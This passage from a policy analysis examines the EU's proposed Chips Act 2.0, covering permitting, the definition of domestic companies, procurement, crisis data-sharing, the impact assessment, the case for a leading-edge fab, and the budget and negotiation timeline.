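A plant currently counts as first-of-a-kind only if it offers something not yet "substantively present" in the EU. Under the proposal, it would have to offer something not "sufficiently present" to ensure Europe's supply. A project similar to an existing one could therefore qualify if it reduced a dangerous dependence. For example, a second European plant for packaging diodes might qualify if it was more automated than the first. The new wording is more useful but easier to exploit, since almost any company can argue that Europe needs more of what it makes. The Commission would have to consider the risk of overcapacity.

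The proposal would replace the two kinds of plant status in the 2023 Act with a single status, the "European semiconductor technology initiative". Companies could apply without seeking a subsidy, and the Commission would decide within three months of a complete application. State aid would still need separate approval, for which the proposal sets no deadline.

Each government would also have to name one office to handle all the permits for a project. The European Commission calculates that permitting and design take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing countries, and that a year's delay adds about 5% to a project's cost. For a €20 billion fab:

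extra cost = 7.5 ÷ 12 × 5% × €20 billion = €625 million

The 12-month limit would recover only part of this. A permit that now takes 18 months would arrive six months sooner, saving €500 million by the same calculation. A permit that takes ten months is already within the limit. The 12 months also start only when the application is complete, and the office has 45 days to check that it is.

### Who counts as "domestic"

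Only "domestic undertakings" could carry out strategic projects or join the new data platform. Under Article 2's broad definition, a company qualifies if its owner is based in the EU, in a country that has a free-trade agreement or chip partnership with the EU, or in one that has signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on public purchasing. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have signed that agreement, so Intel, Samsung and TSMC would count as domestic. A stricter rule for strategic projects would normally limit participation to companies established in the EU, which could include the European subsidiaries of these three companies.

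China has not signed the agreement, so Nexperia would probably not count as domestic while China's Wingtech owns it, even though it has its headquarters in the Netherlands and a fab in Hamburg. Hong Kong has signed separately, so officials would have to identify the real owner behind any holding company there.

The EU has a legal reason for such a broad definition, because the agreement requires it to open much of its public purchasing to companies from the other signatories. But the definition depends on who owns the supplier, not where the chips are made. A hospital could report a domestic supplier for equipment containing chips from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, even though a blockade of Taiwan would cut off those chips.

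### Creating demand for European chips

The 2023 Act mostly supported production. The new proposal is also meant to find buyers, starting with public authorities. From a year after the law takes effect, those buying equipment for critical sectors such as energy, health and transport could ask bidders for a security-of-supply declaration. Bidders would list the companies that supply their chips, describe their second sources and explain what their offer contributes to Europe's supply chain.

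Buyers could use this information to compare offers, but Article 30 requires the criterion to be "ancillary and non-decisive", so it can hardly change who wins a contract. If a supply risk persisted, the Commission could make the declaration compulsory for particular equipment. Even then, buyers could disregard it if considering it raised the cost by more than 25%.

The proposal also covers innovation procurement, in which public bodies buy products that are new or still in development. These purchases can give a start-up its first customer. The Chips Joint Undertaking would help buyers in several countries order together and fit new chips into their systems. Article 10, which sets this out, has no budget and does not oblige anyone to buy.

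For AI chips, the Commission is relying on the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), proposed in the same package. CADA would encourage companies to build data centres in the EU. These would need AI chips, and the Commission hopes European designers could eventually supply some of them. The two laws would also coordinate "grand challenges", large research programmes with a common goal. One would develop processors designed, and where possible made, in the EU for European cloud and AI services. Another might try to cut the energy used in computing by a factor of 1,000.

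CADA could increase Europe's chip imports well before it creates demand for European chips, because data centres need chips when they open and will mostly have to buy American ones for the next few years. Later, data-centre owners would still need a reason to choose an unfamiliar processor, since most AI software already runs well on Nvidia's.

The strategic project for AI chips partly addresses this by funding software as well as hardware. A neutral site would test complete server racks against common benchmarks. Good results would give buyers better evidence than a start-up's own claims, though they would not guarantee orders.

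### Company data and crisis planning

The Commission would spend about €70 million to help set up a platform where chip companies and their customers share data about their supply chains. The platform would build a digital model of the chain, use it to test the effects of disruptions, and warn participants of risks. Each company would see only its own data and anonymous summaries. Joining would be mandatory for production plants with the new status and optional for other companies.

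If a serious disruption seemed likely, the Commission could demand information before the Council declared a crisis, which would correct one of the clearest faults of the 2023 Act. However, companies that had joined the platform would be exempt from individual requests, and the platform is designed to share data in aggregate. In another dispute like the one over Nexperia, officials would need to know which factories were about to run out of which diodes. An average of three weeks' stock across the car industry would not show that one factory had only three days' worth. Officials might therefore get more useful information from companies that had not joined the platform, because they could still send those companies individual requests.

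The European Commission also seems not to have updated its analysis of how the law affects companies' rights. The analysis still assumes that the Commission can demand information only after the crisis stage begins, but the proposal would let it do so earlier.

A less noticed part of the proposal, which could do more for carmakers, would let the Commission declare a sector "risk-prone" and recommend precautions. If companies did not follow them, it could order measures such as stockpiles or second suppliers for particular chips. The car industry is one of the sectors it has in mind. Holding eight more weeks' stock of all the chips carmakers use would add about $18 to the cost of a car, on the assumptions used earlier, and would have covered the worst weeks of the Nexperia crisis.

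The legal test for a crisis would stay the same, so a shortage that mainly stopped car production might again fail it. The Commission also plans to publish a blueprint for chip crises by the second quarter of 2027. It will set out who does what before and during a crisis and draw on the exercise held in November 2025. The blueprint is separate from the proposed law and could be ready before it.

### The impact assessment and its critics

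The European Commission compared three options. The first was to keep the 2023 Act as it is. The second was to improve conditions for the whole industry through research money, training, faster permits, wider first-of-a-kind rules and the data platform, while relying on foreign companies to bring leading-edge production to Europe. The Commission preferred the third, "strategic sovereignty", which adds strategic projects, innovation procurement and the declaration for public buyers.

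In its summary, the European Commission concludes that the benefits of this option outweigh the costs "over the medium to long term". The costs it can estimate precisely are small. Answering a request for information would take a large company up to ten working days and cost about €2,783. Each request would cost companies at most €1.34 million in total, which implies about 480 companies. The strategic projects would cost thousands of times more, and their public funding depends on a budget that the EU has not agreed.

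The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first draft partly because it could not tell what the measures would cost in total or who would pay. It also doubted the need for measures to increase demand when global demand for chips was already so high, and asked the Commission to provide better evidence that they were needed or drop the claim. This objection is only partly convincing, because a new European fab could struggle to win orders even when buyers are desperate for chips from established suppliers.

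The Board approved the revised version in March with reservations, which the European Commission published. The Board asked how the strategic projects and the demand measures would be ready in time to support each other, and whether European plants could compete in the long run despite their higher costs. Both problems had contributed to the failure of Intel's German fab project.

European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), published on 20 November, is milder. It found that the Commission had consulted widely and tested the effects on small companies, but that the assessment had no operational objectives, discussed other EU policies only briefly and could have explained more about the limits of its data. Similarly, the annexes list indicators such as the EU's market share and wafer capacity but set no targets for them, a gap the European Court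 of Auditors had already criticised in the 2023 Act.

### The argument for a leading-edge fab

Article 19 gives the highest priority to an "open foundry" that any customer could use to make advanced chips. It would combine leading-edge production with advanced packaging, including chiplets (small chips that work together in one package). The European Commission thinks pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033. The early end of that range looks optimistic, since EU money for the project is unlikely before 2028 and even TSMC needed more than four years for its first Arizona fab.

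The case for building the fab has four premises:

1. Demand for AI chips will keep growing.
2. Relying on foreign fabs for these chips is dangerous.
3. A European fab would reduce that reliance.
4. Enough customers would use it.

The best-known counterargument comes from Jan-Peter Kleinhans, then at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. In *The lack of semiconductor manufacturing in Europe* (2021), he argued that a European 2 nm fab was a bad investment because a foundry depends on orders from chip designers, and Europe had very few who needed the newest nodes. He wanted the EU to strengthen chip design first.

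Kleinhans wrote before the AI boom, which has made this premise much stronger, because many chip designers would now welcome another leading-edge supplier. But the European fab would have to sell its chips in the 2030s, in competition with the plants that TSMC and others are already building, so today's shortage is weak evidence of the prices the fab could charge then.

The premise that dependence is dangerous holds for a war over Taiwan or a long American export ban, either of which could do Europe serious harm. A European fab would not help with the more sudden risk that an American company withdraws a model or a cloud service.

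No European company can run a leading-edge process at commercial scale, and the European Commission accepts that the proposed European fab needs "credible technology and manufacturing partners". Japan's Rapidus, for example, developed its 2 nm process with the American company IBM. If the European fab used American technology, US export law would probably apply to it. If it used TSMC's or Samsung's technology, it would depend on their engineers, at least at first. It would also need imported memory. The fab would therefore offer more protection against a blockade of Taiwan than against a dispute with the United States.

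**Customers.** This is the weakest premise. Suppose the fab could process 35,000 wafers a month, like Intel's Leixlip plant, and charged €15,000 for each. If wafers made up 20% of the price at which customers sold their finished chips, those customers would need sales of:

35,000 × 12 × €15,000 ÷ 0.2 = €31.5 billion a year

That is more than half the value of all the chips the EU used in 2024. European fabless companies earn only about 1% of the world's fabless revenue, so most orders would have to come from abroad.

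Self-driving cars could provide some of the missing demand. If European carmakers put one large processor in each of two million cars a year, and each wafer yielded 100 working processors, they would need about 1,700 wafers a month, or 5% of the fab's capacity. Ten million cars a year would need 24%. Europe's potential demand is therefore larger than when Kleinhans wrote, but still far too small to fill a fab.

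The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* reaches a similar conclusion, warning that the EU risks "trying to achieve too much with too little" by concentrating on advanced chips, where Europe's capacities do not match its needs. It favours building on the EU's existing strengths instead.

A new European fab would offer the same service as TSMC at a higher cost and with no record, whereas TSMC started with a service that hardly any other company specialised in. Supporters of a fab can still cite TSMC as a precedent for building one before there is much local demand. It began in 1987 with money from Taiwan's government and technology from Philips, when Taiwan had few chip designers. It relied heavily on foreign customers, and many local design companies grew up around it later.

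A safer approach would be to fund designers first and build the fab only after customers had committed to buying a large part of its output. Article 19 only requires the foundry to consider what potential customers need. Waiting for firm orders would delay the fab, but it would reduce the risk of building an expensive plant that sits empty. Meanwhile, the designers would have their chips made elsewhere, perhaps in Taiwan or Arizona. Moving a finished design to another fab is costly, and they would need to start preparing a version for the European process well before the plant opened.

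### Support for chip designers

A chip design company needs engineers, software and access to someone else's fab, so public money goes further in design than in manufacturing. The EU already supports design companies through the Chips Fund, but mostly when they are young. Besides the €300 million that went to 24 start-ups, EU-backed private funds had invested €116 million in 31 companies by May 2026, the European Commission reports. That is an average of €3.7 million per company. The Commission now wants to put more money into companies that are ready to expand.

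The EU's online design platform also needs tools from the few big suppliers of design software. In May the EU was still negotiating with them and expected to finish by autumn. The first full services were due by the end of 2026.

The proposed €8 to 12 billion project for leading-edge design would be much larger. If each chip and its software cost €500 million to develop, the money would cover 16 to 24 chips. Nvidia spent about $12.9 billion on research and development in the year to January 2025, so European designers are unlikely to match it across the whole market. They have a better chance in areas such as car processors and low-power AI chips for factory machines, where they would be close to large customers. The Commission suggests a possible goal of chips from 100 fabless start-ups by 2035, with ten of the companies worth more than a billion.

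The Commission's evaluation found that a lack of capital encourages growing firms to move abroad or sell to foreign buyers. Under the proposed definition, a start-up bought by an American company would still count as domestic.

### What governments and companies want

Ministers from all 27 member states signed a declaration in September 2025 calling for a stronger Chips Act. They may find it harder to agree on which countries get the factories. Strategic projects must have a cross-border dimension, which gives smaller countries a way to take part, but most of the jobs from a leading-edge plant would still go to one or two places.

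Chipmakers want public support without too many limits on foreign partners. SEMI (2025), an international association of chipmakers and their suppliers, made 30 recommendations before the proposal came out and urged the EU to stay open to global partnerships. Its many American and Asian members would benefit from the broad definition of a domestic company. SEMI's European branch welcomed the proposal, according to EMSNow's *European Commission Presents Chips Act 2.0 at SEMI Europe Policy Forum*.

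The wider technology industry asked for more money and faster decisions. DIGITALEUROPE's *Priorities for the Revision of the European Chips Act* (2025) called for €200 billion of public and private investment by 2035, a central EU budget line for chips, and approval of strategic projects in under seven months. The proposed Chips Act 2.0 sets no overall sum and allows up to 12 months for permits.

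Orgalim, which represents technology industries that buy many chips, criticised the 2023 Act in *From Crisis to Strategic Vision* (2025) for overambitious targets, slow procedures and a narrow scope. It wanted a European chip industry that could compete on price as well as technology. The proposal addresses the narrow scope but does much less about price, although manufacturers told the Commission that high energy costs were a major obstacle.

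Regions could apply for a new label, "European Semiconductor Region of Excellence". They would need their national government's support and a ten-year plan covering energy, water, land and training. The label would bring no money itself, though it may help a region's applications for EU funds. Saxony and other established chip regions could meet the conditions most easily, so the label may do little to spread the industry to other regions.

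The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have little reason to oppose the proposal, which treats their companies as domestic, though the United States may dislike two of its provisions. The first would require plants with the new status to assure the Commission that no foreign government's supply orders could stop them from meeting their EU duties. The second would let the Commission issue its own order if another country ordered an EU-based chip company to give it priority during a crisis. China has more to object to because the definition excludes its companies from most of the benefits.

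### The budget and the negotiations

Funding for the strategic projects depends on the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, especially a proposed European Competitiveness Fund. The European Commission says it can request the money only later. National governments must approve the budget unanimously, but only a qualified majority of them must approve the Chips Act. The EU could therefore pass the law and still lack the money for these projects.

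The proposal is with the European Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy. A Council working group on industry discussed the impact assessment with the Commission on 22 June, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Impact assessment report accompanying the draft proposal for a Regulation* (2026). Parliament and the Council still appeared to be forming their positions in early December. They must then agree on a common text.

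The 2023 Act entered into force just over 19 months after it was proposed. At the same pace, the Chips Act 2.0 would enter into force in January 2028, when the new budget begins, and the 2023 Act remains in force until then. The declaration for public buyers would become available a year after the new Act enters into force.
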